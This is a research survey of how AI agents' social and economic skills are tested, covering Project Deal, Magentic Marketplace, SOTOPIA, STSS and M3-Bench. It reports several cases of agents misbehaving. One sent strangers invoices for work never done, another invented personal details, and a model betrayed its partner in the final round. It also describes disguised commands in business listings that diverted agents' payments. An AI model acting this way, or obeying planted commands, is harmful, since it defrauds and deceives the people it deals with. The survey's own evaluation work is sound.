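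A test from December 2026 shows another gap between the simulation and real business. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents had to invent a business and find their own customers. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money within 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, though it made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost an average of $203, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256. Three days is a short time to build a business, so these losses are weak evidence of how the agents would do over a full year. They do show how much Vending-Bench helps the agent by providing a known product, a good location and a steady supply of customers from the start.

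AI agents have also acted dishonestly outside simulations. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked its messages, the agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it had never done. The agents' fake invoices totalled $12,431, and the researchers cancelled them. None of the seven agents earned any revenue in 72 hours.

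A stronger test of whether the simulation predicts real performance would run several models in both the simulation and real shops, with the same tools and instructions, and check whether the models that earn more in one also earn more in the other. Andon Labs had installed seven machines in company offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It could rotate the models among such sites every few weeks so that no single model served all the customers who play pranks.

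## Project Deal: agents trading real goods for their owners

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market in which agents bargained with each other, rather than with people as in Project Vend. For one week, Claude agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, reports how well the agents traded and whether their owners could tell a good agent from a weaker one.

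Economists had already begun to study such markets in theory. For instance, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) discuss agents that search, negotiate and pay on people's behalf. Experiments had mostly used invented goods, so nobody was left with a bad purchase.

### From interview to exchange

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes. Participants said what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave, and their answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. After the experiment, its owner received that amount as a gift card, plus what the agent earned from sales and minus what it spent on purchases.

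The agents traded on Slack. A program picked them in random order, and on its turn an agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary English without a set procedure and could not consult their owners before agreeing to a price.

One participant wanted a bicycle and had asked for an agent that talked like an "exasperated cowboy down on his luck". A colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repair for about $75. The buyer's agent complained about the holes in his boots, pointed out the bike's faults and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

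### Four markets with the same people and goods

Anthropic ran four of these markets at the same time, with the same participants, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was one of the all-Opus markets. Participants did not learn which one it was until they had completed a survey about all four.

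Anthropic randomly assigned the models separately for each of the two mixed markets, so many participants had Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Comparing each of these participants' results across the two markets removes the influence of their goods, minimum prices and instructions. A simple comparison of Opus users with Haiku users could reflect what they owned, because someone who offers attractive goods at low prices will sell a lot with any agent.

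The same buyer paid $65 for the folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

### What the stronger model earned

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. An item was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, though chance could explain that difference.

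To compare prices, Anthropic used a statistical model that allows for each item's usual price and for differences between the markets:

price = item + market + 2.68 (if Opus sells) − 2.45 (if Opus buys)

Opus therefore earned sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. The table applies these estimates to an item that would cost $20 if Haiku represented both sides. It also shows the average prices that agents actually agreed on in each pairing, as reported by dgallitelli, a personal blog that summarises Anthropic's technical appendix.

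| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Estimate for the $20 item | Average price of all deals | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 | $19.69 | 52 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 | $18.84 | 104 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 | $24.18 | 93 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 | $18.63 | 115 |

The two price columns differ partly because each pairing traded different goods. The gap between $24.18 and $18.63 may exist because Opus sellers sold weaker buyers more expensive things, but the blog treats it as evidence that Opus exploited those buyers. When the buyer used Opus, Opus sellers got no more than Haiku sellers did. This could be due to the mix of goods, or Opus may have a clear advantage as a seller only against a weaker buyer. The formula can't show which explanation is right because it assumes Opus sellers have the same advantage against both kinds of buyer.

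An advantage of about $2.50 per item is large relative to the median price of $12 and the average of $20.05, but it adds up to little for each owner. The real market had 186 deals, or 5.4 per participant counting both purchases and sales, so better prices would have been worth roughly $14 to each owner over the week.

A higher price moves money from one owner to another, while an extra deal can benefit both. But Opus agents may have made some of their extra deals by reaching popular items before Haiku agents did. If so, giving everyone Opus would not give everyone two more deals. Anthropic adds that Opus may have been better at finding promising trades, which would make the price estimates too high.

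Simulations also suggest that the choice of model affects the deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents bargain on behalf of consumers and merchants and found that some models got much better deals than others. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, leading models achieved 98.9% efficiency and basic ones 91.0%. The leading models also bargained for longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the basic models.

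### What the owners noticed

For the survey, participants saw their results from all four markets without knowing which models had represented them. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. On another seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

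Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The prices and ratings fit this conclusion, but 28 people are too few to show that owners had no preference. Even if 70% of all owners would prefer their Opus results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time.

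The fairness scale could also hide a real difference if participants took 1 to mean unfair to the buyer and 7 to mean unfair to the seller. An Opus agent that charged too much would then lower the average, and one that paid too little would raise it. These effects could cancel out, leaving an average near 4 even if many deals were lopsided.

One likely reason satisfaction did not follow prices more closely is that owners rarely know what another agent would have achieved. A seller who expected $30 for a broken bike may be pleased with $38, not knowing that $65 was possible. Participants in Project Deal could at least compare four results, while someone in an ordinary market would see only one. A company that relied on customer ratings to check its agents might therefore not notice that they were consistently losing money.

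The other reason is that owners care about more than price. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Judged on price alone, the agent would have done well if it got a bargain, but most people have little use for a second identical snowboard. Finding something the owner really wants may matter more than overpaying by $2.45. Prices can therefore show losses that aren't reflected in owners' satisfaction, but not whether a purchase was worth making.

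Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel published in September, measured how well agents knew what their owners wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books. When these were compared two at a time, the agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order as their owners, while guessing would get about 50%. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, and less because they traded badly.

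### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants wanted a friendly agent. One said he did not want to seem like a haggler because the other traders were his colleagues. But a different participant told his agent to start with very low offers. According to dgallitelli, about 41% asked for aggressive bargaining.

Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid an estimated 56 cents more, which could also be due to chance.

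This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models. Participants chose their own bargaining style, and those who chose an aggressive one may have differed in other ways. The estimate for buyers also has a margin of error of about $4 in either direction, so hard bargaining could have saved them as much as using Opus did. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

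Project Swap tested the effect of instructions more directly than Project Deal did. Anthropic repeated every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This supports Project Deal's conclusion, although both experiments used Claude agents and Anthropic employees.

### Colleagues, small stakes and no human market

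The participants worked for the company that made the AI and had volunteered to have it trade for them for a week. They received money to spend, most items were cheap, and everyone would meet their trading partners at the office. These conditions probably encouraged goodwill. Of those asked, 46% were willing to pay for such a service, which suggests interest among AI enthusiasts but is not a reliable guide to demand among the public.

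Project Deal also had no market in which people bargained for themselves. The number of deals in the real market was about a third of the number of items listed, but without such a market to compare it with, we can't tell whether this is a good result. The same employees might have sold more through a noticeboard, or much less. Comparing Opus with Haiku shows which model does better, but it doesn't show whether either does better than its owner would.

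None of the main measures covered honesty. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent said it had been busy moving into a new home and mentioned an unusual chair. It had invented these details, apparently because it was imitating a person chatting online. The invention did no harm here, and the outing went ahead. But a false excuse or a made-up rival bid could win a better price and raise an agent's score in a test that counts only money.

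Anthropic has since been consulting law firms on how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other party's interests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026).

### Magentic Marketplace: a simulated market with known values

Two months before Project Deal, Microsoft had tested agents on both sides of a larger market, but with invented customers and goods. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which one group of agents shops on behalf of customers and another represents restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, message them, receive an offer and pay. Businesses can reply and make offers but cannot search for customers.

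Each customer wants between one and three items and one or two further features, such as live music or parking. The agent has to find a business that provides all of them, preferably at a low price. Bansal and colleagues score each purchase as follows:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. Value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas in a restaurant with live music. If the plate costs $11 on average, its value is $22. Buying it for $10 in a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $12. Buying it for $9 in a restaurant without music gives −$9, a loss of the full price.

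This avoids Project Deal's difficulty in judging whether a purchase was worthwhile, because the researchers decide in advance what each customer wants and how much it is worth. It is also less realistic, since real people may be happy with the flautas without the music, or change their minds when they see the menu. Project Deal could have calculated something similar from the interviews, in which sellers gave their minimum prices. If the owner of the folding bike had been willing to take $30, for example, the gain would have been $8 with Haiku and $35 with Opus.

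The leading models of 2025 did fairly well in this simulation. When they searched for themselves, most of them achieved more for customers than a program that always chose the cheapest business with the right items and ignored the other requirements. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total when the researchers supplied the three best matches.

When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to do minimal reasoning, so its result may underestimate what the model can do. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

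A tendency to accept the first offer probably contributed to these losses. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. The smallest advantage, however, was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Order in the search results mattered much less to the leading models.

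Accepting the first offer loses nothing if all the offers are equally good. But when a later offer would have been better, it costs the customer money and rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of lowering their prices. A customer who sees only the completed purchase has no reason to suspect a loss, just as an owner in Project Deal could not tell from a single sale that a better agent would have got more.

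One sale in Project Deal shows how more bidding can help, though the project did not test whether agents accepted first offers too readily. Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competition among several agents raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. Opus gained from both a higher opening price and competition between buyers, so the example does not show how much each contributed.

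In both experiments, an owner's results depended on the model, but in Magentic Marketplace newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o handled long lists better than GPT-5 did with minimal reasoning, though it was much easier to manipulate. Bansal and colleagues tested resistance to manipulation by adding misleading text to some businesses' descriptions, including false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors and commands disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the disguised commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

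Project Deal had no comparable test. Its sellers were colleagues getting rid of unwanted belongings, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies might have much stronger reasons to design messages to influence agents.

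## How the cases score social competence, and what the scores miss

Tests can detect different things depending on whether they score a goal reached in the world, a relationship counter, a rating by a person or a model judge, or an outcome for the whole group. In Project Deal, for example, prices revealed a disadvantage that the owners' ratings did not.

For each case, the table lists the main scores, the co-players, and the main *confounder*, which is something other than social skill that could explain a good or bad result.

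| Case | Type of score | Co-players | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarDojo | Goal reached; friendship counter in two tasks | Scripted villagers | Finding the way and judging space |
| GovSim | Group outcome | Copies of the same model | Working out a sustainable harvest |
| Concordia Contest | The agent's own gains, tallied by a language model | Other agents on the same small model | Quality of the scaffold |
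| Nepalese town | Group outcome: wages, prices, wealth | Copies of the same model | Faulty conversation tools |
| AIvilization | Group outcome: prices, wealth | Agents partly steered by players | Pricing formula and job rules |
| Emergence World | Group outcome; declared relationships; model judge for lies | Agents on the same or mixed models | Roles that invite conflict; neglect of energy |
| Vending-Bench | Goal reached: money earned | A formula for customers; models as suppliers and rivals | Instruction that only the balance counts |
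| Project Vend | Goal reached: the shop's profit | People | Customers who tested the agent; changing tools |
| Project Deal | Goal reached: deals and prices; owners' ratings | Agents from the same developer | Owners' ignorance of better deals |

### One broken promise, four verdicts

Suppose an agent wants to plant its field. On Monday it brings its neighbour a jar of honey, which he likes, and promises to help with his harvest on Saturday if he helps with the planting now. They finish planting that evening. On Saturday the agent stays at home to gather its own crops, and some of the neighbour's rot. The agent ends the week with 28 baskets and the neighbour with 30. If the agent had kept its word, it would have had 20 and he would have had 40.

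A program that checks for seeds in every row marks the task as complete on Monday evening, so what happens on Saturday doesn't affect the score. If the goal is to earn as much as possible by the end of the week, breaking the promise raises the agent's score from 20 to 28.

A friendship counter with Stardew Valley's rules adds 45 points for a gift the neighbour likes and 20 for the conversation. It then subtracts two points for each of the next five days without a conversation, so the agent finishes the week 55 points ahead. The counter has no rule about promises, so working all day on Saturday would have earned the agent only the usual points for saying hello.

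A rating depends on how much the judge reads. Monday's conversation contains a thoughtful gift and a fair offer, so it might earn nine out of ten. A judge who also reads Saturday's record might give three, or seven if planting the field seems more important than keeping the promise.

The group outcome barely changes, falling from 60 baskets to 58. Equality improves, with the Gini coefficient dropping from 0.17 to 0.02, because the agent's gain and the neighbour's loss leave them with nearly the same amount. Smith and colleagues' proposed measure, the share of players who cooperate, could detect the broken promise, but only if the researchers had classified helping on Saturday as the cooperative choice.

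### SOTOPIA: seven ratings instead of one

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) scores social competence on seven dimensions. Two agents play characters with private goals. For example, one wants to sell an antique chair for $90 and the other wants to buy it for $80. They alternate for up to 20 turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave. The study tested four models from 2023 on 450 tasks, made up of 90 scenarios with five pairs of characters each.

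GPT-4 then rated each character. To check its ratings, people rated 200 of the episodes using the same instructions. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Dimension | Range | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
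| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | – |

The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so no judge could have matched them perfectly. But when GPT-4 differed from the human average, it more often scored higher than lower, and its scores for secrets and social rules were often above the whole range of human ratings. A broken promise should lower the score for social rules, which was one of the scores GPT-4 judged least reliably.

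The secrets dimension could even reward the agent in the honey example. It measures whether a character successfully hides a secret or a secret intention, so an agent that planned all along to stay at home on Saturday would get full marks for concealing that plan.

The overall score is the plain average of the seven dimensions, a method that *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) also uses. Suppose a judge who has read the record of the whole week gives the promise-breaker 9 for its goal, 9 for believability, 3 for knowledge, 4 for material benefit, 0 for secrets, −3 for the relationship and −4 for social rules. The average is 18 / 7, or about 2.6. An honest agent whose neighbour politely refused to help might get 2, 9, 3, 0, 0, 2 and 0 in the same order, an average of about 2.3. The promise-breaker ranks higher because its lead on goal and material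 benefit outweighs its lower scores for the relationship and social rules.

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with people on the 20 hardest tasks, the overall average obscured a gap in reaching goals. GPT-4 scored 4.85 for reaching its goal when paired with people, who scored 5.95, but the averages of all seven dimensions were almost equal, at about 2.6 and 2.7. GPT-4 was also wordier, using 45.5 words per turn compared with 16.8 for people. When bargaining, it sometimes opened with its target price, such as $454, where a person began at $400.

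An episode lasts at most 20 turns, so it usually ends before an agent could keep or break a promise about Saturday. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links many episodes into a longer history. Agents with a simple memory became worse at reaching their goals as the history grew, while people continued to do well. However, the study rates only goals and believability, so a broken promise would affect the score only if it made the agent less successful or less believable.

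*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) uses GPT-4's ratings to train agents as well as to test them. If GPT-4 is too lenient about broken rules, agents trained this way may learn that breaking rules barely lowers their ratings, and GPT-4 would then be a poor choice of judge for the final test.

### STSS: counting who turned up

*Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) scores agents on their actions instead of their words, because an agent can promise something and never do it. The test, Social Tasks in Sandbox Simulation (STSS), takes place in Smallville. It has 30 task templates, such as holding a party, arranging a meeting with a professor or asking a friend to fetch library books. One agent receives the task, and 10 to 12 other characters know nothing about it.

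A program then checks who was where, when, and doing what. For a party, the score is the number of guests who came divided by the number the agent was supposed to attract. An appointment earns full marks if both participants carry out the agreed activity together, and half marks if the location is wrong. The program also filters activities by keyword, so a passer-by does not count as a guest.

Wang and colleagues also tested agents on 325 conversations taken from such simulations. An agent succeeded if it conveyed or agreed on all the necessary details. They used two scaffolds, the original from Smallville and one that also made the agent plan how to achieve its social goal. The table gives results for models from 2023.

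| Model and scaffold | Conversation success | Score for actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 37.2% | 0.324 |
| GPT-4, original | 61.5% | 0.399 |
| GPT-3.5, with planning | 75.1% | 0.431 |
| GPT-4, with planning | 81.2% | 0.550 |

The two columns measure different things, so the drop from one to the other is not a precise estimate of how many promises failed. But one case shows how agents can agree to a plan and then not carry it out. An agent named Wolfgang persuaded several others to exercise with him in the park at six in the morning, though most of them did not wake up until seven.

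Wolfgang's low score may not have been his fault. GPT-3.5 ran the other characters and the detailed simulation of everyone's movements. A more thoughtful agent might have checked when its friends normally got up, but even a perfect invitation could have failed. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in *SOTOPIA*, where GPT-4 could not find a mutual friend because its partner, Llama 2, kept ignoring its questions.

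Scoring by actions also leaves the case of the broken promise unsettled, because the researchers still have to decide which actions matter. The episode earns full marks if it is scored as a request for help, since the neighbour planted the field, but zero if it is scored as an appointment for Saturday. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out the other characters' feelings. They ran each simulation only once because a full set of 30 tasks cost about $300.

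### M3-Bench: actions, reasons and words

An agent that says one thing and later does another may have lied or changed its mind. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish such cases by scoring what an agent does, the reasons it gives and what it says to others. Its 24 games have four levels of difficulty, from single choices between two players, through repeated games and group problems, to games with hidden information such as poker. Agents play with and without conversation, and each pairing of a model with an opponent runs for 50 episodes.

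A program scores the actions. Claude Opus 4.5 judges the reasons and the messages, for example by rating how much an agent intends to deceive and whether its actions fit its promises. It makes each judgement five times, and the final rating is the median. Fifty people also played all the games. The table shows average scores at the hardest level for some of the 11 models, all from 2025 or very early 2026.

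| Player | Actions | Reasons | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 83.2 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini-3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Models set to reason at length gave excellent reasons but communicated poorly. Xie and colleagues list the same underlying model for both Gemini entries, so the reasoning setting probably caused much of the difference between them. If scored on actions alone, the two entries would have been less than two points apart.

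Xie and colleagues also conclude that people are much more consistent than models across the three scores. The averages in the table support this only for the models that reason at length. Human scores span 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 for GPT-5.1 and 2.1 for Claude. But averages can hide mismatches within single games. In a simplified poker game, GPT-5.1 scored 90 for its actions and 76 for its communication, while people scored 72 and 68.

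One recorded game closely resembles the broken promise. Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and both knew when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds, then betrayed its partner in the last. Its rating for self-interest had already risen from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in rounds four to nine, and it reached 94 in the tenth. Its tone stayed friendly, but its commitments weakened. Someone who watched only the first nine rounds would have judged it a reliable partner.

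This method could show whether the agent in Monday's conversation already planned to stay at home. But Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Another concern is that the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated its own communication along with the other models' and gave itself the highest average at this level. Xie and colleagues found no significant favouritism towards models from the same company, and their main findings held when they rescored some episodes with another judge.

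### Online Agent-as-a-Judge: creating the situation

All these methods work only if something revealing happens during the test. If nobody asks the agent for a favour, its record contains no broken promises. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from the games company KRAFTON, therefore puts the judge inside the simulation. It uses a household of five relatives, one of whom is secretly the judge.

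The judge checks 32 criteria written by people, such as adapting to the listener, remembering earlier worries and handling an insult. To test whether a relative follows through on a request, it might ask for a cup of coffee and watch whether the coffee arrives. It returns a pass or a fail. If it has too little evidence, it returns "insufficient" and can try again. Two comparison judges used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, but could only study records of ordinary household life. One read the whole record at once, and the other could search it.

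| Measure | Judge in the household | Reads the record | Searches the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a pass or fail | 92% | 56% | 54% |
| Agreement with people | 70% | 33% | 40% |
| Agreement on conflict and broken norms | 96% | 17% | 17% |
| Agreement on memory | 33% | 0% | 14% |

The gap in agreement exaggerates the difference in judgement, because Ryu and colleagues counted every "insufficient" as a disagreement. Dividing agreement by the share of cases with a verdict gives a rough accuracy of 76% for the judge in the household and 74% for the one that searched the record. The judge in the household did better mainly because it found more evidence. Ryu and colleagues also write that the other methods do not lose by reasoning worse.

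For the broken promise, the judge could play the neighbour, accept the honey, help with the planting and wait in its field on Saturday. The existing criteria also cover the reverse, where a relative lies or breaks a promise and the tested agent has to respond.

An active judge can accidentally give away the answer. If the neighbour called on Saturday morning to say, "You promised to help me today," an agent that had forgotten would be reminded, and the judge might credit it with a good memory. Ryu and colleagues try to prevent this by rejecting questions that supply the behaviour under test. Producing a full set of criteria took about 21 minutes, compared with an hour for a human designer.

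### How far to trust a model judge

SOTOPIA, M3-Bench and Online Agent-as-a-Judge all rely on a language model's judgments. This practice has some support. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports earlier research finding that GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. But that research concerned answers from chat assistants, which are easier to judge than a week of dealings between neighbours.

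Judges also have systematic biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to overlook bad reasoning when the final result is correct. A judge that focuses on results might excuse the broken promise because the field got planted. The paper also cites an earlier test that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. False references and attractive formatting influence people too.

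*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same texts did not. A judge could therefore appear to confirm that an agent is as reliable as it claims when people would disagree.

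Adding more judges may not solve this, because models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the errors of larger, more accurate ones were highly correlated, even across companies. It also cites evidence that a group of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias. A high correlation with people's scores doesn't guarantee correct scores either. If a judge always gave two points more than people did, the correlation would be perfect and every score would be wrong. *JuICE* (2026) cites a similar argument that agreement on final results alone cannot show that a judge is reliable.

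When researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct for it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest form of this correction, the true share of passes is:

true share = (observed share − wrongly passed) / (correctly passed − wrongly passed)

An agent's true score can be estimated from its raw score if we know what share of good cases the judge passes and what share of bad cases it passes. In Ryu and colleagues' study, the judge in the household passed 82% of the cases that people passed and failed 60% of those that people failed. If it passed all the other failures, it wrongly passed 40% of bad cases. Two agents with raw scores of 50% and 70% would then have true scores of about 24% and 71%, so the raw scores would greatly understate the difference between them. This correction works only if the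 judge makes errors at the same rates with both agents, which is doubtful if it prefers one agent's style.

### Separating social skill from everything else

Even with better judges, other confounders would remain. The results from StarDojo suggest that an agent that cannot find its way to a neighbour will score poorly on friendship, however it is measured. Someone choosing an agent for a job may not care why it failed, but the cause matters to anyone trying to improve it, and separate tests can help to find it. STSS compares talk with action, and Piatti and colleagues tested their models' arithmetic and planning outside the fishery.

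Scripted characters cannot be hurt, and they hold a grudge only if a programmer has written one, though a simple grudge takes very little code. The rule-based players in M3-Bench include *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's previous move, so it punishes each betrayal once. A scripted neighbour could refuse to lend anything for a month after a broken promise. But the programmer has to foresee every kind of offence, whereas a model playing the neighbour can react to an unexpected insult.

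Relationship counters have a different weakness, which is that they may reward the wrong actions. If the shed of a neighbour who loves cake catches fire, a counter might add 80 points for bringing him cake and none for bringing water. Tests with such conflicts would show whether an agent attends to the neighbour's needs or to the points. An agent can also raise a counter without caring about anyone, but this is less serious, because people cannot observe each other's motives directly either, and a neighbour may enjoy regular visits whatever the reason for them.

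The scaffold can matter more than the model. In STSS, adding the planning step to the scaffold raised the score for actions by 0.107 with GPT-3.5 and by 0.151 with GPT-4. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised it by 0.075 with the original scaffold and by 0.119 with planning. Wang and colleagues argue that a test should cover the whole agent, since people use models through scaffolds. That is reasonable as long as the model and scaffold are both named with the score. Testing every model with every scaffold shows how much each contributes.

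Less visible software can also have a large effect. In the simulated Nepalese town, Regmi and colleagues found that a program that read gpt-oss-20b's output corrupted between 16% and 35% of the model's actions. Without the repair, these errors could have been mistaken for bad decisions. The rules of the environment can also affect results. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) had four artificial buyers and four sellers trade under different market rules with the same incentives. Changing the rules altered the outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did, so a ranking of agents under one set of rules may not hold under another.

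A single total can also hide the failure of a whole class of actions. In the Nepalese town, three conversation tools that almost never worked caused 79.6% of all failures, while the other tools failed 4.0% of the time. These figures imply that about 83% of all tool calls succeeded, even though hardly any agents could start a conversation. In STSS, GPT-4 with the original scaffold scored 0.399 overall but zero on both appointments and invitations to join an outing. Readers need a total to compare agents quickly, but they also need the score for each class of action.

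Several controls could show why the agent failed to help on Saturday. Researchers could restart the simulation that morning many times, changing one thing in each version:

- **Location:** place the agent at the edge of the neighbour's field. If it now helps, it probably had trouble getting there.
- **Memory:** add Monday's conversation to the agent's prompt. If it helps, it had probably forgotten.
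- **Temptation:** remove the crops waiting in the agent's own field. If it helps only then, the extra baskets probably mattered more to it than the promise.
- **Punishment:** vary whether the neighbour can refuse future favours. If the agent helps only when he can, it is probably responding to the penalty.
- **Model and scaffold:** replace each separately, then both together.

The memory test needs careful wording, because a reminder about the promise alone would hint that the researchers consider it important. A complete log of the week's conversations would restore the information without drawing attention to it. The test should also run under the same conditions as the full simulation. Regmi and colleagues found no errors when they checked a model's tool use with only three tools and its most predictable setting, but the model did make tool-use errors when it worked in the town.

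## Whether results carry over to people

Some researchers want to know whether an agent that scores well in a simulated community will also do well among real people, which is a question of predictive validity. Others want to know whether a community of agents behaves as a community of people would, so that they can study markets or laws without recruiting anyone. A positive result on one question does not imply a positive result on the other. An agent can negotiate quite unlike a person and still get good deals from people, and a simulation that reproduced human behaviour exactly would include agents who treat their neighbours badly.

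### Cooking with copies and with people

In a competitive game, one player's mistake usually helps the other, while in a cooperative game it hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an agent expects the other player to play perfectly. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points and gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake. Agents had learned to beat experts at Go by playing against themselves, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was poor preparation for teamwork.

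They tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, not language models. Some trained with copies of themselves, some with a population of similar agents, and others with a program that imitated recordings of people playing together. In the test, each agent cooked with a second imitation program, which Carroll and colleagues had built from separate recordings.

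Agents that had never trained with human data did very well with agents like themselves and much worse with the imitation human. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained on human data scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than it had been with the imitation human.

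People probably narrowed the gap by adapting. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually kept going round in one direction, bumping into their partner until the partner gave way. A person can learn to step aside, but the imitation program could not learn during a game. Tests with the imitation program therefore showed which agent was better but exaggerated its lead.

The same problem could arise in tests such as GovSim, in which all the agents are copies of one model. The parallel is imperfect, because language models learn from human writing and may share many human conventions that the Overcooked agents could not learn. But copies of one model can still agree on a plan that would puzzle anyone else.

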